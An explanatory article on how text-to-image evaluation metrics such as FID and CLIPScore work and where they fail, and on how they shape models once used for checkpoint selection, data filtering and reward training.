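# Evaluation metrics for text-to-image models and their role as implicit objectives

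## Text-to-image models and how a metric becomes an objective

A text-to-image model produces an image to match a written description, called a prompt. Examples include Stable Diffusion, FLUX, Google's Nano Banana and the image generator in ChatGPT.

A prompt leaves most of the picture open. In TechRadar's *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT*, a reviewer asked both products for a Victorian greenhouse inside a snow globe during a thunderstorm. ChatGPT's version was ornate and golden-lit, while Google's was a plainer, dark-framed miniature on a wet tabletop. There is no correct picture to compare either one with, so developers need a metric, a rule that turns images into a number, to judge whether a new model beats the old one. The best-known metrics cover realism (FID), agreement with the prompt (CLIPScore, TIFA) and visual appeal. Broad benchmarks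 such as HEIM also cover bias, toxicity, originality and other qualities.

Developers also use these numbers to decide which models, settings and training images to keep, and some now train models to optimize them directly. A metric first used to evaluate finished models can thus become an objective that shapes new ones.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Many text-to-image models are diffusion models. In training, a program adds random noise to a real image, and a neural network estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The training loss is the squared difference between the estimated noise and the actual noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of it using the network's estimate, and repeats this step, typically a few dozen times.

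Sampled this way, images often follow the prompt only loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they randomly blanked out the condition (in their experiments a class label such as "malamute"; in a text-to-image model, the prompt), so that one network learned to estimate noise both with and without it. At each sampling step the network then runs twice, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

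$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{cond}}$ is the noise estimate given the prompt, $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$ the estimate given an empty prompt, and $\omega$ the guidance scale. At $\omega = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\omega = 1$ the formula returns the ordinary estimate, and above 1 it overshoots in the direction of the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1 + w$, so their $w = 0$ is $\omega = 1$.)

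The guidance scale can be changed freely after training, and different metrics favour very different values of it. On small ImageNet pictures, Ho and Salimans got their best FID, 1.55 (lower is better), at $\omega = 1.1$, but at $\omega = 5$ it had worsened to 26.22. The Inception Score, an older quality metric that is high when an image classifier can label the pictures with confidence, rose from 54 without guidance to 260 at $\omega = 5$. Tuning by FID would therefore leave guidance almost off, while tuning by Inception Score would raise it to the highest value tested. The strongly guided pictures were individually more convincing, but they varied less and their colours were saturated.

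### Encoders and CLIP

Most automatic metrics first pass the image through an encoder instead of working directly on its pixels. An encoder is a trained network that turns an image or a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called its features or embedding. A good encoder gives similar embeddings to inputs with similar content. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

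CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose embeddings share a single space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, embeds all of them, and computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. The loss is low when each image is most similar to its own caption and each caption to its own image:

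$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ is learned during training and sets how sharply the loss separates near misses from the right match. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step contrasts the true pairs with more than a billion wrong ones.

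Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but the model learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching whole captions to whole images. That task probably explains much of what CLIP-based scores miss, because a batch will seldom contain both "a red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball", and so the loss depends little on whether the encoders can tell such captions apart.

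Several seemingly independent metrics and datasets depend on CLIP. CLIPScore is a rescaled CLIP similarity. HPS, a widely used predictor of human preference, is CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes. The aesthetic subset of the LAION-5B training data was selected using a linear estimator on top of CLIP, according to *LAION-5B* (2022). Even the open replacements for CLIP that were trained on LAION data depend on the original model, because it was used to filter that data, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out. When several of these scores improve together, they therefore provide less independent evidence of a better model than their number suggests.

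### What the metrics compare

Some metrics compare sets of images. FID, the main one, measures how far the overall feature statistics of a large number of generated images (commonly 50,000) are from those of real images. It doesn't score individual images. It also doesn't use the prompts, so the score would stay the same if every image were paired with the wrong prompt.

Other metrics score one image at a time, usually against its prompt. CLIPScore compares embeddings of the image and the prompt. TIFA and similar metrics use a language model to turn the prompt into questions, have a second model answer them from the image, and report the share of correct answers. Aesthetic predictors score the image without the prompt. None of these metrics measures variety, so a model could return the same excellent image of a dog for every request for a dog without lowering its score, whereas a metric that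 scores sets of images could detect the repetition. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) calls metrics on sets distribution-level and metrics on single images instance-level.

Human ratings are the third kind. In *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (HEIM), Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well an image matches its description. Arena, a public leaderboard, shows users two images from unnamed models and records which one they prefer. Collecting human ratings is slow and expensive, which has led to a hybrid, the preference model, a network trained on human choices between images to predict which one people will prefer. A trained preference model scores images automatically, but its scores are predictions and can be wrong.

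The word "alignment" has two meanings in AI research. Lee and colleagues define it as whether the image is semantically correct given the text, and most work on image generation uses it in that sense. Elsewhere, it means getting a system to act in accordance with human intentions and values. One set of HEIM prompts consists of real user requests likely to yield hateful, violent or sexual images. A model that drew exactly what those prompts describe would have excellent alignment in the first sense and terrible alignment in the second. The two can also differ on harmless prompts. In one of HEIM's examples, DALL-E 2 followed its prompts decently in both English and Chinese, but when depicting people it produced only women with similar skin tones. "Prompt alignment" and "faithfulness" are less ambiguous names for agreement between image and prompt.

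### From metric to objective

A metric is a number that people read to judge a model. A loss is a number that the training algorithm reduces by calculating how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect it, then adjusting the parameters accordingly. A reward is a score given to a finished output during training, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. To be used as a loss, a metric must be differentiable so that the algorithm can calculate the effect of each parameter, whereas a reward can come from anything that returns a score.

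The same formula can serve in any of these roles. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used a question-based faithfulness score as a reward. They had a language model turn 10,000 prompts into 182,000 yes/no questions and rewarded each image for its share of "yes" answers, alongside other rewards. Their loss was still a squared error on the network's predictions, much as in ordinary diffusion training. The reward only set how strongly the network was pushed towards or away from reproducing each image. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses an FID-type distance directly as the loss.

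A metric is an implicit objective when it shapes a model through people's choices rather than through the training loss. Suppose a team trains a model for a month with the ordinary denoising loss and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters, every night. It then computes FID for all thirty checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest value. FID was never in the loss, but it determined which model the public received. If a rejected checkpoint drew better hands and FID did not capture the difference, the released model lacks that improvement.

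Research teams also use metrics to choose which checkpoint to keep. *Everything at Every Scale* (2026), which deals with small images and no prompts, reports the checkpoint with the lowest FID and calls this the standard convention. FID reached its minimum, about 2.6, after 160,000 training steps. At 400,000 steps, FID had risen to 3.87 but the Inception Score was still rising, so choosing by Inception Score would have given a different model from the same run. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) chooses checkpoints by the target reward, measured every ten steps on the full set of test prompts. Some of the prompts in the later evaluation come from the same set, so the target reward is a rather weak check on the result.

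Developers also use metrics to choose settings, typically the guidance scale $\omega$. *Greedy Growing Enables High-Resolution Pixel-Based Diffusion Models* (2024) describes it as common practice to plot FID against CLIPScore at a range of scales and choose a point on the curve. The chosen scale therefore depends on what the metrics reward. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), the preference model HPS v2 scored pictures of an astronaut on a horse at 31.5 when $\omega$ was 5.5 and at 32.6 when $\omega$ was 20. The pictures had begun to deteriorate at the higher scale, so a developer who relied on the score would have chosen the worse setting.

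Filtering the training data is a second way a metric becomes an objective. The builders of LAION-5B discarded image-text pairs with low CLIP similarity and kept some 5.85 billion. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) puts the discarded share at about 90% of the candidates. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of the remaining pairs, including the aesthetic subset. Newer pipelines use a general vision-language model to score images. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), such a model scored candidate images from 0 to 100 on several qualities. The developers removed images whose required text was missing or illegible, then those scoring below 60 for prompt-following, and kept the top 70% of the rest by aesthetic score. Less than half of their two curated photograph collections remained. Filters like these make whatever they undervalue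 rarer in the data, and no later choice of checkpoint can fully restore it.

The third route is to train the model directly on the metric, using it as a reward or loss. This optimizes the metric most strongly, because thousands of small adjustments toward a higher score can produce images that a team would never have found by choosing among thirty existing checkpoints.

Goodhart's law is the warning that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once they were used as instruments of control, and Strathern later gave the idea its familiar general wording (*Why machines will still not rule the world*, 2026). This happens because the measure is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing one cares about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large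 Models*, write $r^{*}$ for what developers want from an output and $\tilde{r}$ for the proxy. The two tend to rise together early in training. Stronger optimisation moves the model towards outputs unlike those on which the proxy was built, and reward hacking can then occur, with superficial features raising $\tilde{r}$ while $r^{*}$ falls.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and its severity depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that optimizing the proxy remains useful if very high scores come mostly from very good outputs. If they come mostly from large errors in the proxy, the benefit shrinks towards nothing, and in the worst case further optimization does harm. Ban and colleagues observed the harmful case when they trained the image model FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone. The reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell.

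## Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are an older family of image generators in which one network produces images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The usual metric at the time, the Inception Score, didn't use real images, so it couldn't measure how closely a model's output resembled its training data.

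FID was already an implicit objective in the paper that introduced it. Heusel and colleagues looked for large learning rates at which training stayed stable, taking a falling FID as a sign of stability, and they stopped training once the best models' FID no longer improved.

### How to compute FID

The calculation starts from a reference set of real images and a set of generated ones.

1. Pass every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Ignore the predicted class and keep the 2,048 features from the network's last pooling layer.
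2. For each set, compute the mean $\mu$ of these features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
3. Put the two means and two covariances into the Fréchet formula, where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

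The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the spreads and correlations differ more. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the power ½ is a matrix square root. If both sets of features follow Gaussian distributions, the result is the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them, which is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

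With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 in generated ones. The means contribute $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the standard deviations contribute $(1-2)^2 = 1$, so the FID is 2.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and by mixing in unrelated ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage in every case, whereas the Inception Score sometimes fluctuated or stayed flat.

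### Different distributions with a score of zero

FID depends only on means and covariances, so it can't distinguish distributions that share them. Suppose a feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability in real images, and −2, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8 in generated images. Both distributions have mean 0. The variance is 1 for the real images and $\frac{1}{8}\cdot 4 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot 4 = 1$ for the generated ones. The FID is therefore 0, even though the two sets have no values in common.

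This could not happen if the features were Gaussian, because a mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) applied three standard statistical tests to the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday scenes, and all three overwhelmingly rejected the Gaussian assumption. This is unsurprising, since a network trained to separate 1,000 classes should produce features that form many clusters.

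Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, exploited the blind spot by adjusting the pixels of 512 random-noise images by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their features approached those of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, yet their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out ImageNet photographs. Both numbers are large because the sets are so small. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such images by accident, since Chen optimized against the same reference set that was used to compute the score. But when FID is the target, an optimizer can lower it without producing a recognizable picture.

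### Sample size and resizing

Two random samples of real photographs come from the same distribution, so a perfect metric would give a distance of zero between them. Chen got an FID of about 24 with 2,000 small photographs in each sample, and about 2 with 25,000. Each sample's covariance matrix has over four million entries, and random errors in estimating them usually raise the FID. With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated matrix cannot have full rank.

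Jayasumana and colleagues scored Stable Diffusion on samples of different sizes and found that a reliable FID required more than 20,000 images. Chong and Forsyth found that the bias from finite samples differs between models, so changing the sample size can reverse their ranking. They proposed computing FID at several sizes and extrapolating to an infinite sample. This corrects the bias, but still assumes that the image features follow a Gaussian distribution.

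Inception takes images of a fixed size, so evaluators have to resize all others. Parmar and colleagues found that resizing and compression can change FID significantly. Some resizing routines discard pixels without smoothing the image first, which leaves jagged edges and alters the features. Two teams can therefore report different FIDs for the same generator, and FIDs from different papers are comparable only if the sample size, reference set and image processing match.

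### Features learned from ImageNet classes

Inception was trained to tell ImageNet classes apart, so its features need not retain information that doesn't help with that task. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of an image influence the score. They held the statistics of 49,999 generated images fixed, added one more image, and calculated how changes to each of its regions would alter FID.

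For generated portraits, the influential regions lay mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, and the regions coincided with whatever object Inception had recognized, such as a seat belt or a bow tie. The maps for cat pictures were more sensible because ImageNet has several cat classes.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID without improving any individual image. They grouped a generator's images by their most likely class according to Inception, then selected images so that each class appeared as often as it did among real images. For portraits, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, and on four other datasets it fell by 8% to 11%. When they measured the same selections with CLIP features, the distance fell by about 2% at most, so most of the gain in FID came from matching ImageNet classes.

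This can also happen unintentionally. When FastGAN was trained using a network pre-trained on ImageNet, it reached an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images worse.

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test of FID against human judgement. They generated 100,000 images with each of 41 models, covering four datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects and animals), ImageNet, faces and bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants viewed images one at a time, some generated and some from the training data, and judged whether each was real. The 207,000 responses gave each model a human error rate, which is higher when its images are harder to tell from real ones.

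Diffusion models had the highest human error rates on three datasets and matched GANs on faces, yet GANs often had the better FID. Outside CIFAR-10, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human results. Because FID compares sets of images, a model that produces realistic but repetitive images should score worse. Stein and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether this explained the diffusion models' scores, and found that one GAN, GigaGAN, had less variety within each class than most of the diffusion models but still had a better FID.

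They then kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without class labels, and most of the disagreement with the participants' judgments disappeared. This suggests that the features, rather than the formula, were the main cause of the disagreement in that comparison. The image generators tested are now old, and each imitated one fixed dataset instead of following free-form prompts, so the study provides little evidence about how FID would rank current text-to-image systems.

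### Prompts and variety

In the standard test, the model generates images from COCO captions, and FID compares these images with COCO photographs. Because FID doesn't use the prompts, papers on text-to-image models usually report a CLIP-based score as well.

FID also merges fidelity (how realistic the images are) with diversity (how much of the real variety they cover). Take one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in real images, and three generators:

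| Generated mean | Generated standard deviation | Problem | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Images are off target | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.5 | Images are too alike | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1.5 | Images are too scattered | 0.25 |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell which fault to fix. The sampling noise described above can also hide a fault. When Chen pulled a set of real features 10% closer to their average to imitate a mild loss of variety, FID improved very slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43.

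Precision and recall measure the two qualities separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space, and recall is the share of real images that have generated ones nearby. Recall can overstate coverage, because a few well-placed images may count as covering a large region. *CADMA* (2026) therefore pairs each real image with at most one generated image. The unmatched images on each side show where a generator produces too few or too many images.

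### CMMD, MIND and other replacements

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which replaces both the encoder and the formula. It uses CLIP features and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which rests on a similarity function $k$:

$$k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are features of two real images, $y$ and $y'$ are features of two generated images, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The formula adds the average similarity among real images to the average similarity among generated images, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. With this choice of $k$, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. For the two distributions that FID could not separate, the result is about 0.15 at $\sigma = 1$. CMMD sets $\sigma$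 to 10 and multiplies the result by 1,000 to make it readable.

CMMD does not assume a Gaussian distribution, its estimate has no sample-size bias, and it stabilizes with far fewer images than FID. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the two metrics on Muse, a text-to-image model that refines an image over several steps. They generated images for 1,633 prompts with the full procedure and with a shortened one, and three raters judged each pair. The raters preferred the full version in 92.5% of cases and the shortened one in 6.9%. FID ranked the shortened version higher (18.42 against 21.40, where lower is better), while CMMD ranked the full version higher (0.721 against 0.951, where lower is also better). This is a strong counterexample to FID but weaker evidence for CMMD, since it involves only two versions of one model.

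CMMD corrects FID's statistical problems and uses broader features, but it still does not measure whether images match the prompt, and it combines fidelity and diversity in one score. It also depends on CLIP, as other metrics do, while FID has the advantage of using a different network.

*MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent proposal from Google DeepMind, changes only the formula. It projects all the features onto a random direction, so that each image becomes a single number. It then sorts the real and generated numbers, takes the squared difference between numbers of equal rank, and averages the result over many directions. In the earlier example, every −1 lines up with a −2 or a 0 and every 1 with a 0 or a 2. Each difference is 1, so the average squared difference is 1 (before a scaling factor that keeps MIND's values close to FID's), whereas FID gave 0.

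MIND needs about 5,000 images instead of 50,000, which makes it practical to run during training. It is harder to game than FID, but it can still be gamed. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and altered them imperceptibly to match the mean and covariance of a real dataset. This cut FID to 11% of its starting value and MIND to 31%. Even MIND's smaller drop is a serious error, because the images still looked identical. Standard MIND also still uses Inception features, which depend on ImageNet classes.

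In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead trained an encoder on textures, because networks trained to recognize objects tend to discard fine surface detail. The generator RAR-XXL had an FID of 1.482, marginally better than the 1.491 for a separate set of real photographs. The texture encoder picked up a difference that the Inception features had missed, with a TRIG distance of 0.98 for RAR-XXL and 0.11 for the photographs.

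### The reference set as a norm

All these replacements still measure distance from a chosen set of images. A low score means that the output resembles that set, so it indicates quality only if the set contains what users want. COCO consists of ordinary photographs, so a model that produces excellent watercolours will score poorly against it. A low FID against MJHQ-30K, a set of images made by the generator Midjourney, means that a model's output resembles Midjourney's. An exact copy of the reference set scores zero, and Stein and colleagues note that Fréchet-based metrics are not designed to detect memorized training images.

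The choice of reference set can even determine whether an improvement in the images raises or lowers FID. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six reference sets, matching the prompts to each set and varying the number of denoising steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a preference model. FID also improved on two sets of faces, but it got worse on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, and MJHQ-30K fell in between.

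Lee and Pak attribute the difference to geometry. FID followed precision closely on the face sets, which are concentrated in feature space. It followed recall more closely on the general-purpose sets, which are more spread out, so a loss of variety there could outweigh a gain in quality. The same pattern appeared with DINOv2 features and with a kernel-based distance, so a better encoder does not remove it.

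The density of the reference set accounted for about 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps. That figure comes from only six datasets, and the difference between faces and everything else probably explains much of it, since FID behaved better on MJHQ-30K than on COCO even though MJHQ-30K is less dense. Lee and Pak recommend either using concentrated reference sets, such as faces, or publishing the geometric measurements alongside FID. Concentrated sets are of little use for evaluating a model that has to draw anything a user might describe.

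The reference set also determines which demographic mix scores best. Suppose one feature is 1 when a picture of a doctor shows a woman and 0 when it shows a man, and 20% of the doctors in the reference set are women. A generator that draws women 20% of the time scores 0 on this feature. One that draws equal numbers of women and men scores $(0.2-0.5)^2 + (0.4-0.5)^2 = 0.10$, which is worse. A developer who selects models by FID would therefore favor the reference set's imbalance without having decided that it was desirable.

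How strongly this affects real scores depends on how much the encoder captures about people. Inception has no class for people, and its influential regions in portraits lie mostly outside the face, which may weaken the effect. Stein and colleagues' maps for CLIP show influential regions that include the eyes and lips. An encoder that represents people better than Inception would therefore probably make the score more sensitive to the reference set's demographic mix.

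## CLIPScore

CLIPScore is the longest-established automatic score for prompt alignment. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it as

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

where $c$ is CLIP's embedding of the text and $v$ its embedding of the image. If the cosine similarity is 0.30, the score is 2.5 × 0.30 = 0.75. A negative cosine would count as zero, but Hessel and colleagues never saw one. Their cosines ran from about 0 to 0.4, and the factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1. A model's overall score is the average over all its image-text pairs.

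The factor suits ViT-B/32, the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used. Other versions can produce cosine similarities in a different range, so two CLIPScores are comparable only if they come from the same encoder.

### From judging captions to judging images

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to evaluate captions. A captioning program described a given image, and the score measured how well the description fit. Older metrics counted the words a caption shared with human-written captions, which are expensive to collect. CLIPScore didn't need these reference captions. On 17,000 expert ratings of captions for photographs, its Kendall correlation with the experts was 0.512, compared with 0.501 for the best earlier metric (1 means that two rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means that they are unrelated).

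Researchers on text-to-image models later used CLIPScore to judge images against a given text, rather than captions against a given image. The formula is the same, but the evidence for it on captions doesn't carry over. In *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026), CLIPScore's Kendall correlation with human ratings was only 0.191 on 800 images that five older generators had made from 160 prompts. Part of the drop from the caption results probably reflects a harder test, since the caption data included captions unrelated to their photographs, which are easy to spot. But another metric predicted the same ratings much better. The probability that a large vision-language model would answer "yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt had a correlation of 0.563. In *TIFA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also found that CLIPScore did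 much worse than their question-based metric.

Even for captions, CLIPScore worked best on literal descriptions. Hessel and colleagues compared plain captions with more playful ones. People found the playful caption more engaging in 65% of pairs, but the plain one had the higher CLIPScore in 80%. CLIPScore may be similarly unreliable for images generated from prompts that ask for a mood or a joke.

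### What a single similarity score misses

CLIPScore reduces two embeddings of 512 numbers each to a single number. A crude model shows what information can be lost in the process. Suppose an embedding were just the sum of one vector for each word or visible thing. "A red cube on a blue ball" and "a blue cube on a red ball" would then have identical embeddings, because a sum doesn't depend on order. Three dogs would give $3d$ and five dogs $5d$, where $d$ is the vector for a dog, and cosine similarity couldn't distinguish them because they differ only in length. Adding a vector for "not" to "a dog on the grass" would leave the vectors for the dog and the grass in place, so a picture of a dog on grass would still score well.

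CLIP often behaves as if its embeddings were plain sums, although they are not. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) used more than 50,000 tests that paired a photograph with a correct caption and a copy in which two attributes or two objects were swapped. In another test, the wrong captions were four reorderings of the whole sentence. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) tested counting with 540 images of two to ten objects, each with nine captions that differed only in the number. The table shows how often the correct caption had the highest similarity to the image. For comparison, the first row shows a test by Hessel and colleagues in which the wrong caption named a wrong object.

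| What differs | Example | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | "motorcycle" / "bicycle" | 87% | 50% |
| Attribute binding | "the crouched cat and the open door" / "the open cat and the crouched door" | 62% | 50% |
| Relation | "the horse is eating the grass" / "the grass is eating the horse" | 63% | 50% |
| Word order | a caption and four reorderings | 46% | 20% |
| Count | "two" to "ten" | 32% | 11% |

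CLIP is fairly good at detecting whether the right things are present, but much worse at counting them or judging how they relate. The counting failure comes from the training data, where people seldom give exact numbers for large groups. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* searched 400 million web images and found over 158,000 suitable pictures of two objects, but only about 100 of ten.

CLIPScore handles negation even worse. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP typically gives "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass" indistinguishable embeddings. In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on generated images, using prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Three people checked every requirement in each of 600 images. CLIPScore's Kendall correlation with the human scores was 0.385 for prompts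 with one positive statement and −0.013 for prompts with one negated statement. For the negated prompts, the score therefore gave essentially no information about whether the image was right. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only 90 images, but five other similarity and preference scores also correlated much less with the human scores on negated prompts, even one based on a version of CLIP trained specifically on negated captions.

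Researchers disagree about whether CLIP's insensitivity to word order comes from its training or from comparing two embeddings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues blame the training. They scrambled the words of captions in standard image-search tests, and most models still found the right images almost as often. A model can therefore match captions to images well without learning word order. They then fine-tuned CLIP using captions whose words had been swapped as wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on attributes.

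Those gains may overstate how well the fine-tuning works. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) tested text-only language models on the same benchmark. GPT-2 matched or beat vision-language models of similar size because many of the wrong captions are odd sentences. The fine-tuned CLIP may also have partly learned to recognize odd sentences.

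In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that no amount of training would be enough. They set out conditions for an ideal embedding space and prove that a space which represents basic content correctly cannot also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation. The proof first shows that the best embedding for a picture of two objects is the sum of the two objects' embeddings, rescaled to length 1, which is close to the crude model above. The conditions are demanding, though, because the proof concerns the best possible position of each embedding, whereas a usable metric only needs to score the right image above the wrong one.

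The embeddings also appear to contain information that CLIPScore doesn't use. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that simple linear classifiers, trained on either the image embeddings alone or the text embeddings alone, could recover which attribute belonged to which object. At least for attributes, then, much of the loss seems to happen when CLIPScore compares the image with the text. Kang and colleagues' remedy fits this reading, since it keeps CLIP but changes the comparison. They compare every patch of the image with every word, then use a small network to turn the resulting grid into a score.

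### Generators that share CLIP's weaknesses

Some generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, use CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt. If that encoder produces nearly the same output for "three dogs" and "five dogs", the generator has little information about how many dogs to draw. When it draws the wrong number, CLIPScore barely falls, because the score depends on a similar encoder with a similar weakness. Errors caused by CLIP are therefore among those CLIPScore is least likely to detect. The overlap isn't perfect, since Stable Diffusion uses a separate output for each token in the prompt, which may preserve more detail than the single summary embedding CLIPScore uses.

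For counting, there is good evidence that the text encoder's weakness reaches the images. The team behind *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* trained one generator on standard CLIP text embeddings and another on those of a CLIP fine-tuned to count. On the counting prompts of the DrawBench test set, the share of images with the right number of objects was 24% for the first and 40% for the second. (The second generator may also have trained on the team's curated counting images, which would explain some of the difference.)

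Results for negation were less encouraging. When Elfatairy and colleagues swapped a negation-aware text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy on their benchmark went from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance scales, which could also have affected accuracy. A likely reason for the small change is that the rest of the generator was not retrained to use the encoder's distinction between negated and non-negated prompts.

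Training data can create the same circularity even when a generator uses a different text encoder. LAION-5B was filtered with CLIP, so a model trained on it learns from images that CLIP already scored as good matches for their captions. Its own images will then tend to score well too, including where CLIP is wrong. A rival trained on differently filtered data could follow prompts more faithfully and still not get a higher CLIPScore. The size of this advantage is uncertain. Measuring it would require comparing CLIPScores with human ratings for two generators that differ only in their text encoder or data filter.

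### Social associations in the score

Hessel and colleagues warned that CLIPScore would reflect biases in CLIP's training data. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested this with 92,049 images of men and women in 88 professions, doing 52 activities or with 39 kinds of object. Each image had a correct caption, such as "a woman who is a dentist", and a wrong one with the gender changed. They measured how often the correct caption had the higher CLIPScore, and called a profession, activity or object biased if that rate differed significantly between images of men and images of women.

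By this test, 54.9% of the concepts were biased, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The correct caption outscored the wrong one more reliably for women with "washing", "necklace" and "makeup artist", and for men with "praying", "miner" and "basketball". In one example, the wrong caption scored 0.75 and the correct one 0.72. The 54.9% figure doesn't measure how strong each bias is, and because most concepts had more than 150 images, some of the statistically significant differences could be fairly small.

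The bias can pass into a model trained on the score. Qiu and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward for a captioning model. The model's average score on their images rose from 69.7 to 72.7 (on a scale of 100), but the share of captions with the wrong gender also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. The increase in errors is small but statistically significant, and a developer who tracked only CLIPScore would have missed it.

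CLIPScore is also poor at revealing bias in the models it evaluates. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) varies the example captions that six captioning models receive before describing an image. The gender bias of their output shifted substantially, but CLIPScore changed by at most 0.67, while averaging 25 to 35 (apparently the raw cosine similarity multiplied by 100).

Both studies changed the text and kept the image fixed. Neither tested the reverse case, in which the prompt is "a makeup artist" and the generator can draw either a man or a woman. If CLIP's associations hold in that case too, the picture of a woman would score higher, and a team choosing between models by CLIPScore would unintentionally favor the stereotype.

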